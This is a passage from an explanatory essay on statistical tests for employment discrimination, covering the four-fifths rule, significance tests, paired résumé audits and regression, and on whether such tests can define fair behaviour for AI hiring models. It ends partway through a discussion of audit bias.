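# Statistical tests for discrimination and their limits as specifications of fair AI behaviour

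## What discrimination tests measure and what a behavioural specification needs

Discrimination tests are statistical methods for finding out whether an employer, lender or other decision-maker treats one group worse than another. US courts and regulators have relied on them since at least the 1970s, mostly in disputes about jobs. Employers now use software for part of their applicant screening, often a model trained on records of past employees, and the firms that build these models run the same tests on them before release. Some of these firms, and some laws, define a fair system as one that passes. Whether a test designed to detect discrimination can also define fair behaviour depends on what it measures and what a definition has to do.

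### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US law on employment discrimination, forbids employers with fifteen or more employees to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer can violate it in two ways.

Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. The U.S. Supreme Court called it the most easily understood type of discrimination in *Teamsters v. United States* (1977). In that case, Feliberto Trujillo, a dockman at a trucking company's Denver terminal, had applied in 1967 to become a long-distance driver. A personnel officer told him that he had one strike against him because he was a Chicano, and that the officer knew of no Chicano driver in the system. The person suing must prove a discriminatory motive, although a court can sometimes infer it from the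 difference in treatment alone. Most employers don't state such a motive to applicants, so statistics matter even where motive is the issue. The government also showed in *Teamsters* that Black employees made up 5% of the company's workforce and Spanish-surnamed employees 4%, while only eight of its 1,828 long-distance drivers were Black and five were Spanish-surnamed.

A neutral-looking practice has a disparate impact if it disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification, regardless of motive. In January 2000 the Dial Corporation began to require all applicants at an Iowa sausage plant to take the same strength test, which involved repeatedly lifting 35 pounds to a height of 65 inches. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, sued Dial. According to the EEOC, about 40% of the women and virtually all of the men passed.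 Women had been 46% of new hires before the test and were 15% afterwards. The courts held the test unlawful because of its effect. A jury separately found that Dial's use of the test after April 2001 was intentional discrimination, so the same practice can involve both disparate impact and intentional discrimination.

### The three steps of a disparate-impact case

A gap like Dial's is evidence for only the first step of a case. Under Title VII, the person suing must first show, usually with statistics, that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. If the initial evidence is sufficient, lawyers call it a prima facie case, and the other side must then justify its practice. Even this first step takes judgement. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) gives the example of women firefighters serving Brooklyn. Their numbers could be compared with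 the population of Brooklyn, where they work, or with that of New York City, from which the fire department recruits. Courts have answered such questions differently in different cases, and the choice can change the result of the test.

The employer may then defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Dial argued that its test resembled the work and had reduced injuries. That defence failed, according to the EEOC's fact sheet for employers, *Employment Tests and Selection Procedures*. Expert witnesses established that the test was considerably harder than the job, and that injuries had fallen two years before Dial introduced the test, most likely because of better training and job rotation.

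An employer who justifies the practice can still lose if it refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative that would meet its needs. Ford used a written test of verbal, numerical and spatial reasoning to choose apprentices. A 1991 validation study had linked scores to the job, but the test continued to exclude Black applicants at a significantly higher rate. Other procedures that would have met Ford's needs with a smaller disparity became available, but Ford kept the old test. It later agreed in a settlement to replace the test and pay $8.55 million, so no court ruled on the point. Plaintiffs very rarely win by showing that the employer refused a less discriminatory alternative.

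### Three families of test

The simplest tests compare selection rates, the share of each group's applicants who receive the favourable decision. The comparison can be a difference or a ratio. The best-known version is the four-fifths rule, a 1978 US enforcement guideline that treats a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. An analyst needs only the decisions and each applicant's group.

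A paired audit is an experiment in which researchers submit applications that are identical except for a signal of group membership, often the name at the top, and count how often the replies differ. Because the researchers wrote the applications, they know that the applicants' qualifications cannot explain a systematic difference. The method is easy to apply to software, since one can give a model the same résumé under two names.

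Regression is a statistical technique for analysing records of real decisions, where applicants differ in many ways at once. It estimates how much of the gap between groups remains among people who are alike in other recorded respects, such as experience or education. This remaining gap is called the adjusted disparity. Analysts use regression to study hiring, pay and lending when the groups have different backgrounds.

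These methods can disagree about the same practice without any of them being wrong. A paired audit of Dial's strength test would have found no difference in treatment, since a candidate who could lift the weight passed under any name, but a comparison of selection rates found a ratio of about 0.4. The audit tests whether the group signal itself changes the decision, while the comparison measures how decisions are distributed across groups. Anyone asking whether the strength test was discriminatory has to say which of these they care about before a statistic can help.

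### Effect size and statistical significance

Arguments about these tests usually involve both a gap's effect size, which is how big it is, and its statistical significance, which concerns whether chance could easily have produced it. Two gaps can have the same effect size but differ in significance. In *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, the computer scientist Manish Raghavan and the legal scholar Pauline Kim imagine two firms that each hire 30% of the men who apply and 20% of the women. The ratio of the women's hiring rate to the men's is 0.67 at both, but one firm has 100 applicants of each sex and the other has ten. If the small firm hired one more woman and one fewer man, it would be hiring 30% of the women and 20% of the men.

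A significance test calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least this large if the practice favoured neither group. For the small firm, a standard test called the chi-squared test gives about 60% of the time. For the larger firm it gives about 10%, which is much more suggestive but still misses the conventional 5% cutoff. With 1,000 applicants of each sex and the same hiring rates, chance would produce such a gap less than once in a million times.

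| Applicants of each sex | Men hired | Women hired | Ratio of rates | How often chance alone gives a gap this large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | about 60% |
| 100 | 30 | 20 | 0.67 | about 10% |
| 1,000 | 300 | 200 | 0.67 | less than 0.0001% |

A low figure in the last column is a reason to doubt that the gap arose by chance. It is not the probability that the employer is innocent, and it doesn't measure how much the gap matters, because with enough applicants even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. Courts mostly consider both statistical significance and how much the gap matters, and have no fixed formula for combining them.

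### Evidence, trigger and target

Suppose, then, that a firm's ratio is 0.67. What anyone should do with the number depends on the job they want it for.

A court uses a statistical test for discrimination as evidence about past decisions. A firm accepted some of its applicants, and the court wants to know whether a particular practice caused the difference in acceptance rates between groups. The court can also hear about anything that affects how to read the result, such as the sample size or a recruiting drive that changed who applied.

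An enforcement agency can use the same number as a trigger for closer examination. This was the purpose of the 1978 guideline. If a selection procedure had no adverse impact, the agencies would not require the employer to produce a validity study; if it had, they would regard the procedure as discriminatory unless the employer justified it. A trigger can afford to be crude. When it goes off wrongly, the examination that follows can put the mistake right, at some cost to the employer. (A trigger that fails to go off is more worrying, though the guideline never stopped individuals from bringing their own complaints.)

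A developer can also use the number as a target when building a model. Ordinary machine learning searches for the model that makes the most accurate predictions on a set of data. Raghavan and Kim describe how researchers have added a condition to that search, so that it finds the most accurate model whose ratio of selection rates is at least four-fifths. Commercial developers often use a less automatic process, in which they build a model, test it, remove the pieces of applicant data that contribute to the gap, and rebuild it until it passes. In both cases the pass rates help determine which model is built, whereas the strength test in Dial's case existed before anyone worked out its pass rates.

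Terminology has made the shift hard to notice. Watkins and colleagues point out that "disparate impact" can mean a body of law or a finding that someone has violated it, and that computer scientists also use it to mean a metric. On a widely used definition, a set of decisions has disparate impact if the ratio is 0.8 or lower. A ratio that was originally a reason to look more closely now settles the question, with no chance for an employer to justify the practice or for a plaintiff to point to an alternative.

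### What a specification has to do

A target of this sort is an attempt at a behavioural specification, a statement of what a system must or must not do that is precise enough to build towards and check against. "Never disclose one customer's address to another" is a simple example. "Be fair to applicants" is too vague on its own, because two competent engineers could build very different systems and each sincerely believe they had complied. A statistical test is appealing because it seems to supply the missing precision, but it must meet three demands to work as a specification.

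A behavioural specification must be checkable. Selection rates meet this requirement fairly well, because an employer can check them without knowing who would have been good at the job, which it never learns about the people it rejects. A usable specification has to name the population as well as the number the model must meet, because a model that selects two groups at equal rates in New York may not do so in Atlanta, where different people apply. It also has to fit the kind of output. Some newer systems write a paragraph about a candidate for a recruiter to read, so there is no selection rate to check.

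A specification must also classify cases correctly, accepting fair systems and rejecting unfair ones. A second plant could have the same strength test and pass rates as Dial's, but with work that does consist of lifting 35 pounds to 65 inches all day, and with no gentler test that would identify the people able to do it. Title VII would treat the two plants differently, but a specification consisting only of the ratio could not, because the ratio is the same. A model that scores applicants at random would also pass, as Raghavan and Kim observe, because it selects every group at the same rate, chance aside, though it is useless for choosing employees. One might reply that the second plant's test *is* unfair and the ratio classifies it correctly, because unequal outcomes are themselves the wrong, or a large part of it. That position is coherent, but it means that "correctly" presupposes some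 standard of fairness other than the statistical test, and much of the disagreement over the tests is about that standard.

Finally, the specification must still classify correctly once a system is optimised to meet it. This is the most demanding requirement, and it never applies in full to a test used only as evidence. A metric may track fairness tolerably well across existing systems but stop doing so when developers search for whichever system scores best. For example, an employer could equalise selection rates, and so achieve a perfect ratio, by setting a different cutoff score for each race, but Title VII expressly forbids this for employment tests. Optimisation can also help. Several models often have about the same accuracy but quite different gaps between groups, and a developer under pressure to pass has a reason to look for the one with the smallest gap. An outcome test may therefore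 work as a target, but a good record as a trigger for further examination is not enough to recommend it as one, because there may be no further examination once a system meets a target.

### The positions and what divides them

Supporters of a fixed ratio hold that groups should receive favourable decisions at similar rates. Supporters of paired audits hold that applicants who differ only in their group should receive the same answer. Supporters of regression hold that groups should fare alike once the comparison allows for legitimate differences between them.

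People also disagree about what should follow when a system fails a discrimination test. One view, reflected in the three-step case, is that the decision-maker must then justify the practice. Another is that a disparity matters only so far as it supports a strong inference of intent. The US Department of Justice took this second view in a June 2026 opinion disputing the EEOC's rules. Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026) excerpts the opinion.

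Which of these positions is more plausible depends partly on values and partly on questions that researchers can investigate. These include how often a fixed threshold gives the wrong answer, and how well a test works once the tested party is trying to pass it. It also matters whether a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, treats real applicants as it treated the invented ones in an audit, and whether a numerical outcome can serve as a rule for an AI system or only as a reason to examine one.

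## The view that group selection rates should stay within a fixed ratio

US agencies adopted the four-fifths rule in 1978, after more than a decade of argument about employment tests. The reasons they gave are still a large part of the case for a fixed number.

### Where the number came from

When Congress passed the Civil Rights Act in 1964, many employers chose staff by written tests, which often kept minority applicants out of jobs without any evidence that the tests predicted job performance. Title VII of the Act let employers keep using professionally developed tests that were not designed, intended or used to discriminate. Some employers took this to cover any test written by a professional, as long as they did not mean to exclude anyone. The overview in the EEOC's *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)* says that the government held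 in the late 1960s that intent was irrelevant, and that an employer whose test screened out a higher proportion of minorities had to show that it fairly measured or predicted performance on the job.

The Supreme Court endorsed this principle in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). To leave Duke Power's lowest-paid department, employees needed a high-school education and minimum scores on two aptitude tests. As Colosimo (2010) recounts in *A Primer on Adverse Impact Analysis*, the Court found that these requirements disqualified Black applicants at a substantially higher rate and did not reasonably measure job performance.

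Officials deciding which employers to investigate needed a more definite threshold than "substantially higher," and California supplied one. Thomas (2009), in *Shortcomings of the 80% Rule*, traces the four-fifths figure to a panel of 32 professionals that the state's Fair Employment Practice Commission assembled in 1971. The commission published the resulting guidelines in October 1972. The California regulation originally required both a ratio below four-fifths and a statistically significant difference for a finding of adverse impact. But compliance officers had trouble carrying out significance tests in the field, according to *What Happened in Hazelwood* (1984), a law-journal article that defends the rule, so significance came to matter much less in practice.

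By the end of 1976, US federal agencies had two competing sets of guidelines. In August 1978, four of the agencies agreed on a single set, the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the government now plans to withdraw.

### The rule and its exceptions

The calculation takes one line:

adverse-impact ratio = (selected from group A ÷ applicants from group A) ÷ (selected from group B ÷ applicants from group B)

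Group B is whichever group has the highest selection rate. In an example from the EEOC's *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979), an employer hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. Dividing by the white rate gives ratios of 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75 for the other three groups. Only the American Indian ratio indicates adverse impact, because the Hispanic ratio is exactly four-fifths, not below it. Computer scientists changed the formula when they borrowed it. Watkins and colleagues point out that the new version always puts the majority group's rate in the denominator, which makes sense only if the majority group also has the highest selection rate.

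Under the federal regulations (EEOC, 2024 edition), a group's selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate "will generally be regarded" as evidence of adverse impact, and a rate above that threshold generally will not. The regulations allow exceptions in both directions.

A gap that satisfies the four-fifths rule can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant. The agencies gave the example of an employer who rejects anyone with an arrest record. If national figures showed that this would disqualify 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of non-Hispanic white people, the selection rates would be 90% and 96%, a ratio of about 0.94. The agencies would still find adverse impact, because the figures come from a very large sample and Hispanic people are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified. A good ratio also does not protect an employer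 whose conduct discouraged members of a group from applying.

Conversely, a ratio below 0.80 may mean little if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant. In the agencies' example, an employer selects three of 20 men and one of ten women. The ratio is 0.67, but the agencies would not ask for a validity study on that evidence alone. They could look at results over a longer period, or at other employers' results with the same procedure in similar circumstances. They can also excuse a low ratio if a recruiting campaign brought in an unusual pool of minority or female applicants. But if an employer keeps no records and a group is underrepresented in the job, the agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing data.

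### Why the agencies wanted a rule of thumb

Some employers and professionals criticised the draft and wanted a test of statistical significance instead, while some civil rights groups criticised it because they thought the rule permitted some unlawful discrimination. The agencies replied to the civil rights groups that the rule did not define discrimination, and added in March 1979 that it did not mean they would "tolerate up to 20% discrimination". The rule determined only when an employer would have to supply more information.

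The agencies replied to the employers that most firms hire or promote too few people into any one job for a significance test to be much use. If a firm hires ten of 20 men and five of 20 women, it hires women at half the rate of men, but the difference falls well short of significance at the conventional 5% level. A rule that required significance would exempt most small employers almost regardless of how they treated people. The agencies also noted that people make many everyday decisions without a significance test, and that courts had found adverse impact without one.

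This is a good argument for having a rule of thumb, but it doesn't justify 0.80 in particular, and the agencies didn't justify that figure in their reply to their critics.

### When the ratio and the significance test disagree

The usual significance test for two selection rates is the two-proportion z-test. It compares the observed gap with the gap that chance would typically produce if both groups had the same underlying chance of selection:

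z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for everyone together. The denominator is the standard error. If z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 5% of the time. Enforcers often round 1.96 to two. Morgan (2010), in *Statistical Significance Standards for Basic Adverse Impact Analysis*, reports that the office policing federal contractors used two as its threshold, and that the vast majority of its settlements relied mainly on z-tests.

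Suppose a small employer selects 60 of 200 men (30%) and 21 of 100 women (21%), a ratio of 0.70. The overall selection rate is 27%, so the standard error of the gap is about 0.054. Dividing the gap of 0.09 by this gives a z of about 1.66. A large employer selects 600 of 2,000 men (30%) and 255 of 1,000 women (25.5%). Its gap is half as wide, but the standard error is only about 0.017, so z is about 2.57.

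| | Men selected | Women selected | Ratio | Below 0.80? | z | Significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small employer | 60 of 200 | 21 of 100 | 0.70 | yes | 1.66 | no |
| Large employer | 600 of 2,000 | 255 of 1,000 | 0.85 | no | 2.57 | yes |

The four-fifths rule flags the small employer, while the significance test flags the large one. The small employer's gap could easily be luck, since chance would produce one as large about 10% of the time. The large employer's gap is very unlikely to be luck, and it affects more people. At the men's selection rate, the large employer would have selected 45 more women, compared with nine more at the small employer.

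In real cases, ratio tests and significance tests have given conflicting results in both directions. Data from a 1980s lawsuit against PPG Industries showed that the company had hired 86 of 2,499 white applicants and 24 of 1,050 Black applicants for utility crews. The Black hiring rate was 0.66 times the white rate, but the difference was not statistically significant. In an earlier case from Nassau County, New York, 99 of 113 white candidates and 40 of 55 Black candidates passed an examination. The ratio of pass rates was 0.83, and the difference was statistically significant.

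The z-test becomes unreliable when very few people are selected, so analysts use Fisher's exact test instead. It holds fixed the number of applicants in each group and the total number selected, and calculates how often a random draw would give a result at least as lopsided as the real one. Take the employer who selected three of 20 men and one of ten women. There are 27,405 ways to choose four people from these 30, and 16,245 of them include at most one woman. A random draw would therefore select at most one woman about 59% of the time, which supports the agencies' decision to leave this employer alone.

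*What Happened in Hazelwood* argues for keeping a fixed ratio even though any computer can now run a significance test, partly because significance depends heavily on the size of the employer. A fixed ratio holds large and small employers to the same relative gap. If 70% of white applicants and 65% of Black applicants would pass a test, an employer with 320 applicants from each group has about a 23% chance of a significant result. With ten times as many applicants, the chance rises to about 99%, though the test and the pass rates are the same. In a case against Southwestern Bell, 97% of white clerks and 90% of Black clerks passed a promotion test. The difference was almost four standard errors, but the trial court did not consider it substantial, and the appeal court agreed.

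The other reason is that the z-test assumes independent decisions, and employers often don't make them that way. Suppose two groups of 100 applicants have selection rates of 40% and 60%. If the employer made 200 separate decisions, the difference is 2.83 standard errors. If the applicants came in batches of four who were accepted or rejected together, there were only 25 decisions for each group, and the figure falls to 1.41. An analyst who doesn't know about the batches will be far too confident.

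These points are reasons not to use significance alone, but they don't show that the ratio should be used alone either. The article defends a version of the rule that requires both a ratio below 0.80 and a significant difference, and Colosimo also advises employers to use the two together. But if an employer fails only when both conditions hold, neither employer in the table fails, and the agencies' worry about small employers applies again. The combined rule produces fewer false accusations but misses more disparities, so someone has to decide which error is worse.

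### What recommends a limit on outcomes

Supporters favour a fixed limit partly because it requires little proof. A rejected applicant rarely knows why the employer chose someone else, and software has no motive to discover, but selection rates can still be compared. The EEOC's *Select Issues* (2023), a guidance document without legal force, applied the 1978 calculation to a personality test scored by an algorithm. If 48 of 80 white applicants (60%) and 12 of 40 Black applicants (30%) advance, the ratio is 0.50, however the algorithm works. Under the guidance, an employer may be responsible for such a result even if an outside vendor designed the tool.

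The calculation also does not need any record of who performed well, which supporters count as a strength because such records can be biased. Developers train a hiring model on examples of past workers, each with a label such as a supervisor's rating. Suppose that a firm has 100 men and 100 women, and that half of each group are good at the job. The supervisors correctly rate 50 men as good but recognise only 35 of the 50 good women. A model that reproduces these ratings perfectly will appear to make no errors for either sex, so it will pass any fairness test that compares error rates. But it will select 50% of the men and 35% of the women, a ratio of 0.70, which is below the limit.

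Biased labels can't distort the ratio, because calculating it doesn't involve them, but they can still produce a model that passes when it shouldn't. If 70 of the women had been good at the job and the supervisors had recognised only 50, the model would select both sexes equally and the ratio would be 1.0. A ratio of 0.70 could result from either prejudiced or accurate ratings. The argument from biased labels is strongest for someone who already has reason to think the groups are about equally able and the ratings can't be trusted.

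### Searching among equally accurate models

A limit also gives developers a reason to look for alternatives. The 1978 Guidelines told employers choosing between procedures of substantially equal validity to prefer the one with less adverse impact. An employer using a paper test had to find or commission another, which was slow and expensive. A developer can train many models on the same data in an afternoon by changing the random starting point, the inputs or the settings, and will often find several that are about equally accurate but make different decisions about individuals. Researchers call this model multiplicity.

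Two models can be equally accurate but differ in the gap between the rates at which they select men and women. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of each would do it well. The first model selects 50 men and 30 women, of whom 40 men and 25 women would do well. The second selects 40 men and 40 women, of whom 33 men and 32 women would do well. Each model selects 80 applicants, 65 of them good, and is right about 150 of the 200. The ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.60 for the first model and 1.0 for the second. Both miss 35 good applicants, but the first misses 10 men and 25 women, while the second misses 17 men and 18 women.

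Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, argued that when several models are equally accurate, developers can choose one that produces smaller disparities. They also noted that a firm will find it harder to explain its choice of model to a rejected applicant whom an equally good model would have accepted. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), Black, Koepke, Kim and colleagues proposed that the law should require firms in areas such as employment, housing and credit to make a reasonable search for models with less disparity. The EEOC had taken a narrower position in 2023, warning that an employer could be liable for failing to adopt a less discriminatory algorithm it had considered during development. Watkins and colleagues note that lending regulators may ask for evidence that a firm chose the least discriminatory of the models that provide sufficient value.

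A search can remove more disparity in some cases than in others. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *Fundamental Limits in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, showed that a less discriminatory model almost always exists for a fixed set of people whose outcomes are already known. It is harder to tell whether the same model will do as well on the next set of applicants. They also showed that the possible combinations of accuracy and disparity depend on how common the desired outcome is in each group. If the recorded outcomes differ a great deal, a very accurate model must select the groups at different rates. Despite these limits, they found that search methods that needed little computation worked well at finding models with less disparity.

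Aguinis and Smith (2010), in *Balancing Adverse Impact, Selection Errors, and Employee Performance*, observe that employers often struggle to reach a ratio of 0.80 when they test general mental ability, because average scores differ between ethnic groups. An employer that relies on such a test may have no equally predictive substitute that meets the limit, and must then give up some expected performance, justify the gap or fail. Multiplicity therefore supports requiring firms to search for an alternative, and relaxing the limit when an honest search finds none, more strongly than it supports a limit without exceptions.

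### The random selector

Critics argue that the ratio can't be a measure of fairness, because a model that picks applicants by lottery would pass.

Supporters reasonably answer that a lottery, though a bad way to hire, doesn't disadvantage either group, so a test for group disadvantage should pass it. They add that hiring good staff is a separate requirement, which employers have every reason to impose on themselves. Psychologists raised much the same objection in 1978, worrying that the draft Guidelines encouraged invalid procedures as long as these had no adverse impact. The agencies revised the text to say that any procedure should be as job-related as possible, but still let employers remove the adverse impact instead of proving that a test was valid. In 1979 the agencies added that employers have economic incentives to use valid procedures anyway.

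This works against a lottery for everyone, but less well against a lottery for one group. Suppose again that 100 men and 100 women apply and half of each group would do the job well. An employer assesses the men carefully and selects 40, of whom 36 are good. It then draws 40 women at random, of whom about 20 will be good. The ratio of selection rates is 1.0, but a good man had a 72% chance of selection and a good woman had a 40% chance. The employer's self-interest offers some protection, since assessing the women with equal care would have given it about 16 more good recruits. That protection is weak if few women apply, or if the employer blames the women for the disappointing results.

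Supporters can rule this out by requiring the model to be about as accurate for women as for men. But checking its accuracy needs a record of who performed well, and one of the main reasons for preferring selection rates was that they can be compared without such records.

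## The view that matched applicants should be treated alike

An employer that assesses men carefully but chooses women by lottery can achieve a perfect ratio of selection rates. In the earlier example, a good man had a 72% chance of selection and a good woman 40%. An auditor who submits enough pairs of strong résumés will find that difference, without any record of how past employees performed. A weak résumé has an 8% chance under a man's name and 40% under a woman's. The auditor must therefore analyse strong and weak résumés separately, because the two differences would cancel out in a combined average.

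### The case for equal treatment

Supporters of paired audits start from the ordinary idea that it's unfair for an applicant's group to change the employer's response. If an employer ignores Lakisha's résumé but would have phoned her if the name on it had been Emily, most people would say the employer wronged her, regardless of how many Black employees it has.

This view is largely consistent with US law. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) argue that an employer has engaged in disparate treatment if an applicant's perceived race or sex influences its decision to contact them. This holds whether the employer dislikes a group or believes that its members are less productive on average, and the EEOC's guidelines forbid hiring decisions based on such assumptions. It is less clear whether audit statistics alone could be enough to win a court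 case.

The method also supports causal conclusions, because the researcher randomly assigns names to résumés. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by employees of the staffing company ManpowerGroup, calls such audits the gold standard for causal claims about discrimination.

An employer can meet this standard and still select groups at very different rates if the groups' applications differ. Anyone who thinks unequal outcomes are wrong in themselves will find the standard too lenient.

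### From testers to written applications

Early audits used human testers. Around 1990 the Urban Institute, a research organisation, sent pairs of them, one Black and one white, to apply for the same jobs in Chicago and Washington. In such studies, researchers typically match the testers on height, weight, age, dialect, dress and hairstyle, and train them for several days to interview alike.

*Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004) lists the weaknesses of this design. Matched testers still differ in many ways. They also know the purpose of the study, and one who expects discrimination may unintentionally interview worse. Testers are expensive, so a study can include only a few pairs, and one badly matched pair can distort the result.

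A similar audit in Denver, which Heckman (1998) breaks down by pair of testers in *Detecting Discrimination*, shows how large this last problem can be. In 145 audits, only the white tester got the job in seven cases, and only the Black tester in 12. One pair accounted for ten of those 12 cases and none of the seven. Ten coin tosses would all land the same way about once in 500 attempts, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the employers may have preferred Black applicants or just that particular person.

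Some studies send employers written applications instead of people. Bertrand and Mullainathan started with real résumés from two job websites and removed the names and contact details. They used Boston résumés as templates for Chicago and vice versa, replacing schools and employers with local ones. They then sorted the résumés into higher- and lower-quality groups, and widened the difference by adding features such as volunteering or computer skills to the better ones.

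They then chose first names to signal race, using Massachusetts birth certificates from 1974 to 1979 to find names that were much more common in one racial group than in the other. To check that people made the intended association, they asked 30 members of the public in Chicago about each name. Maurice and Jerome failed this check because many people didn't perceive them as Black names, even though Black families used them far more often.

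For most job advertisements, the researchers chose two higher-quality and two lower-quality résumés that suited the job, and randomly gave one of each pair a Black name and the other a white name. They recorded which applicants received a phone call or email inviting them to an interview. The résumés sent to one employer were comparable but not identical, because an employer would notice a copy. One employer might therefore prefer the white applicant because that résumé was slightly better. Because the names were assigned at random, such differences were equally likely to favour either race, so they can't produce a consistent gap over thousands of applications. An auditor of software can avoid the problem by submitting the same résumé twice, changing only the name.

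### Counting the pairs

A pair of applications can have four outcomes. Let *a* be the number of pairs in which both applicants succeed, *b* the number in which only the white applicant does, *c* the number in which only the Black applicant does, and *n* the total number of pairs. The gap between the two success rates is

(a + b)/n − (a + c)/n = (b − c)/n

Pairs in which both succeed add equally to each group's rate and cancel out, and pairs in which both fail add to neither. Only the pairs with different outcomes carry information about the direction of the gap. If race made no difference, each of these pairs would be equally likely to favour either applicant, like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the split departs from even:

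χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) applies this version to language models. Subtracting one corrects for using a smooth curve to approximate whole-number counts. If race had no effect, the statistic would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time.

In the Washington audit, one of two by the Urban Institute, 60 pairs had different outcomes, split 46 to 14. The difference is 32. Subtracting 1 as a continuity correction gives a statistic of 31² ÷ 60, or about 16.

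| | Both got the job | Neither did | Only the white tester | Only the Black tester | McNemar's statistic | How often chance alone gives a split this uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | 40 | 141 | 46 | 14 | 16.0 | less than 0.01% |
| Chicago | 22 | 147 | 19 | 9 | 2.9 | about 9% |

Heckman emphasises the pairs with the same outcome instead. They made up 75% of the pairs in Washington and 86% in Chicago, and he sees only a slight preference for white applicants in the data. But in most of these pairs neither tester got the job, so we learn little from them about how the employer chooses between people it might hire. At least one tester got the job in 100 of the Washington pairs, and both got it in only 40 of those. The share of pairs with equal outcomes rises whenever jobs are hard to get, so it is a poor measure of equal treatment.

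### Two experiments on US employers

Bertrand and Mullainathan sent 4,870 résumés in 2001 and 2002 to employers advertising sales, clerical, administrative and customer-service jobs in Boston and Chicago newspapers. Résumés with white-sounding names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with Black-sounding names. A white-sounding name raised the callback rate by about as much as eight additional years of experience.

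The results by advertisement show the same pattern. Of the advertisements, 111 produced more callbacks for White applicants and 46 produced more for Black applicants. McNemar's formula gives about 26 for this split, far above 3.84.

Better qualifications also helped white applicants more. The callback rate for white names was 8.5% with a lower-quality résumé and 10.8% with a higher-quality one. For Black names it was 6.2% and 6.7%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

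Kline and colleagues wanted to know whether discrimination was spread evenly among employers or concentrated in a few. Between 2019 and 2021, they applied for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US companies, aiming for 125 jobs at each company, each in a different county. Most jobs received eight applications, in four pairs of one Black and one white name. The researchers sent the pairs a day or two apart so that employers wouldn't become suspicious, and recorded whether the employer tried to contact each applicant within 30 days.

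| | Boston and Chicago, 2001–02 | 108 large companies, 2019–21 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 4,870 | 83,643 |
| Response rate, white names | 9.65% | 25.1% |
| Response rate, Black names | 6.45% | 23.0% |
| Gap in percentage points | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| Black rate divided by white rate | 0.67 | 0.92 |

The later gap is smaller, perhaps because very large employers discriminate less, but it is far too consistent to be due to chance. The names alone caused the gap, but a four-fifths limit on selection rates would miss it because the ratio is 0.92.

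Averages can hide discrimination too. Men and women had almost identical contact rates across the experiment, but some firms favoured men and others favoured women. One clothing retailer discriminated against men clearly enough for the researchers to single it out. The penalty for a Black name was also about 1.4 percentage points larger for women than for men. An analyst who looked at race and sex separately would have missed this difference.

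### Judging a single firm

Kline and colleagues estimate that the 20% of firms that discriminated most were responsible for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Discrimination was especially common among car dealers and related services, where the researchers identified six of the eight firms as discriminating. A typical firm may therefore discriminate less than the industry-wide average, and a few discriminate far more, so the average is a bad guide to any one employer.

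Using audits to judge individual firms takes an enormous amount of data. With roughly 1,000 applications to a firm, the standard error of its estimated gap was often around two percentage points, about the size of the average gap itself. At that standard error, an audit of a firm with a true gap of 2.1 points would produce a significant result only about 18% of the time. Reducing the standard error to half a point would take about 16 times as many applications. Few researchers could send 16,000 invented applications to one company, but an auditor with direct access to its screening software could test that many.

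Testing 108 firms also risks wrongly labelling some as discriminators. At the 5% level, about five firms would fail by chance even if none discriminated. Thirty-one failed, so most of these results were probably correct, but the count alone doesn't show which. The researchers therefore chose a stricter cutoff, at which no more than 5% of the firms they named as discriminators should be innocent. They identified 23 firms, about one of which is likely to be innocent.

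This does not show that the other 85 firms treated applicants fairly. The researchers estimated that at least 61% of the firms discriminated against Black applicants, or at least 40% on very cautious assumptions. The lower estimate amounts to at least 43 firms, which means at least 20 of these 85 discriminated, although the researchers could not confidently identify which ones. When an audit is this imprecise, "no significant difference" is a very weak reason to call a firm fair.

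In *A Discrimination Report Card*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2023) graded 97 of the firms to make the results more usable. They generally gave one firm a worse grade than another only when they were at least 80% confident that it discriminated more. This produced three grades, with two firms in the worst. Taking each firm's industry into account produced four grades, with five firms in the worst and 11 in the best. The five worst firms contacted white applicants 22% more often than Black applicants. Yet the correlation between the grades and the firms' true ranking was only about 0.32, where 1 would be a perfect match.

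An agency can sensibly use industry information to decide where to investigate, but that information would be a strange basis for a verdict, since using it lowers a car dealer's grade partly because of what other dealers did.

### When one group seems more varied

The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman argued in 1993 that even a perfectly matched audit can mislead. An employer calls applicants whose overall quality seems to reach some pass mark, but a résumé shows only part of that quality. Suppose that people with a given résumé have an average quality of 0 in both groups, and that the pass mark is 1. If the standard deviation of quality, a measure of its spread, is 1 in one group and 1.5 in the other, 16% of the first group pass and 25% of the second. The employer has the same average opinion of both groups and applies the same mark to everyone, but the more varied group passes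 more often because more of its members are far above average.

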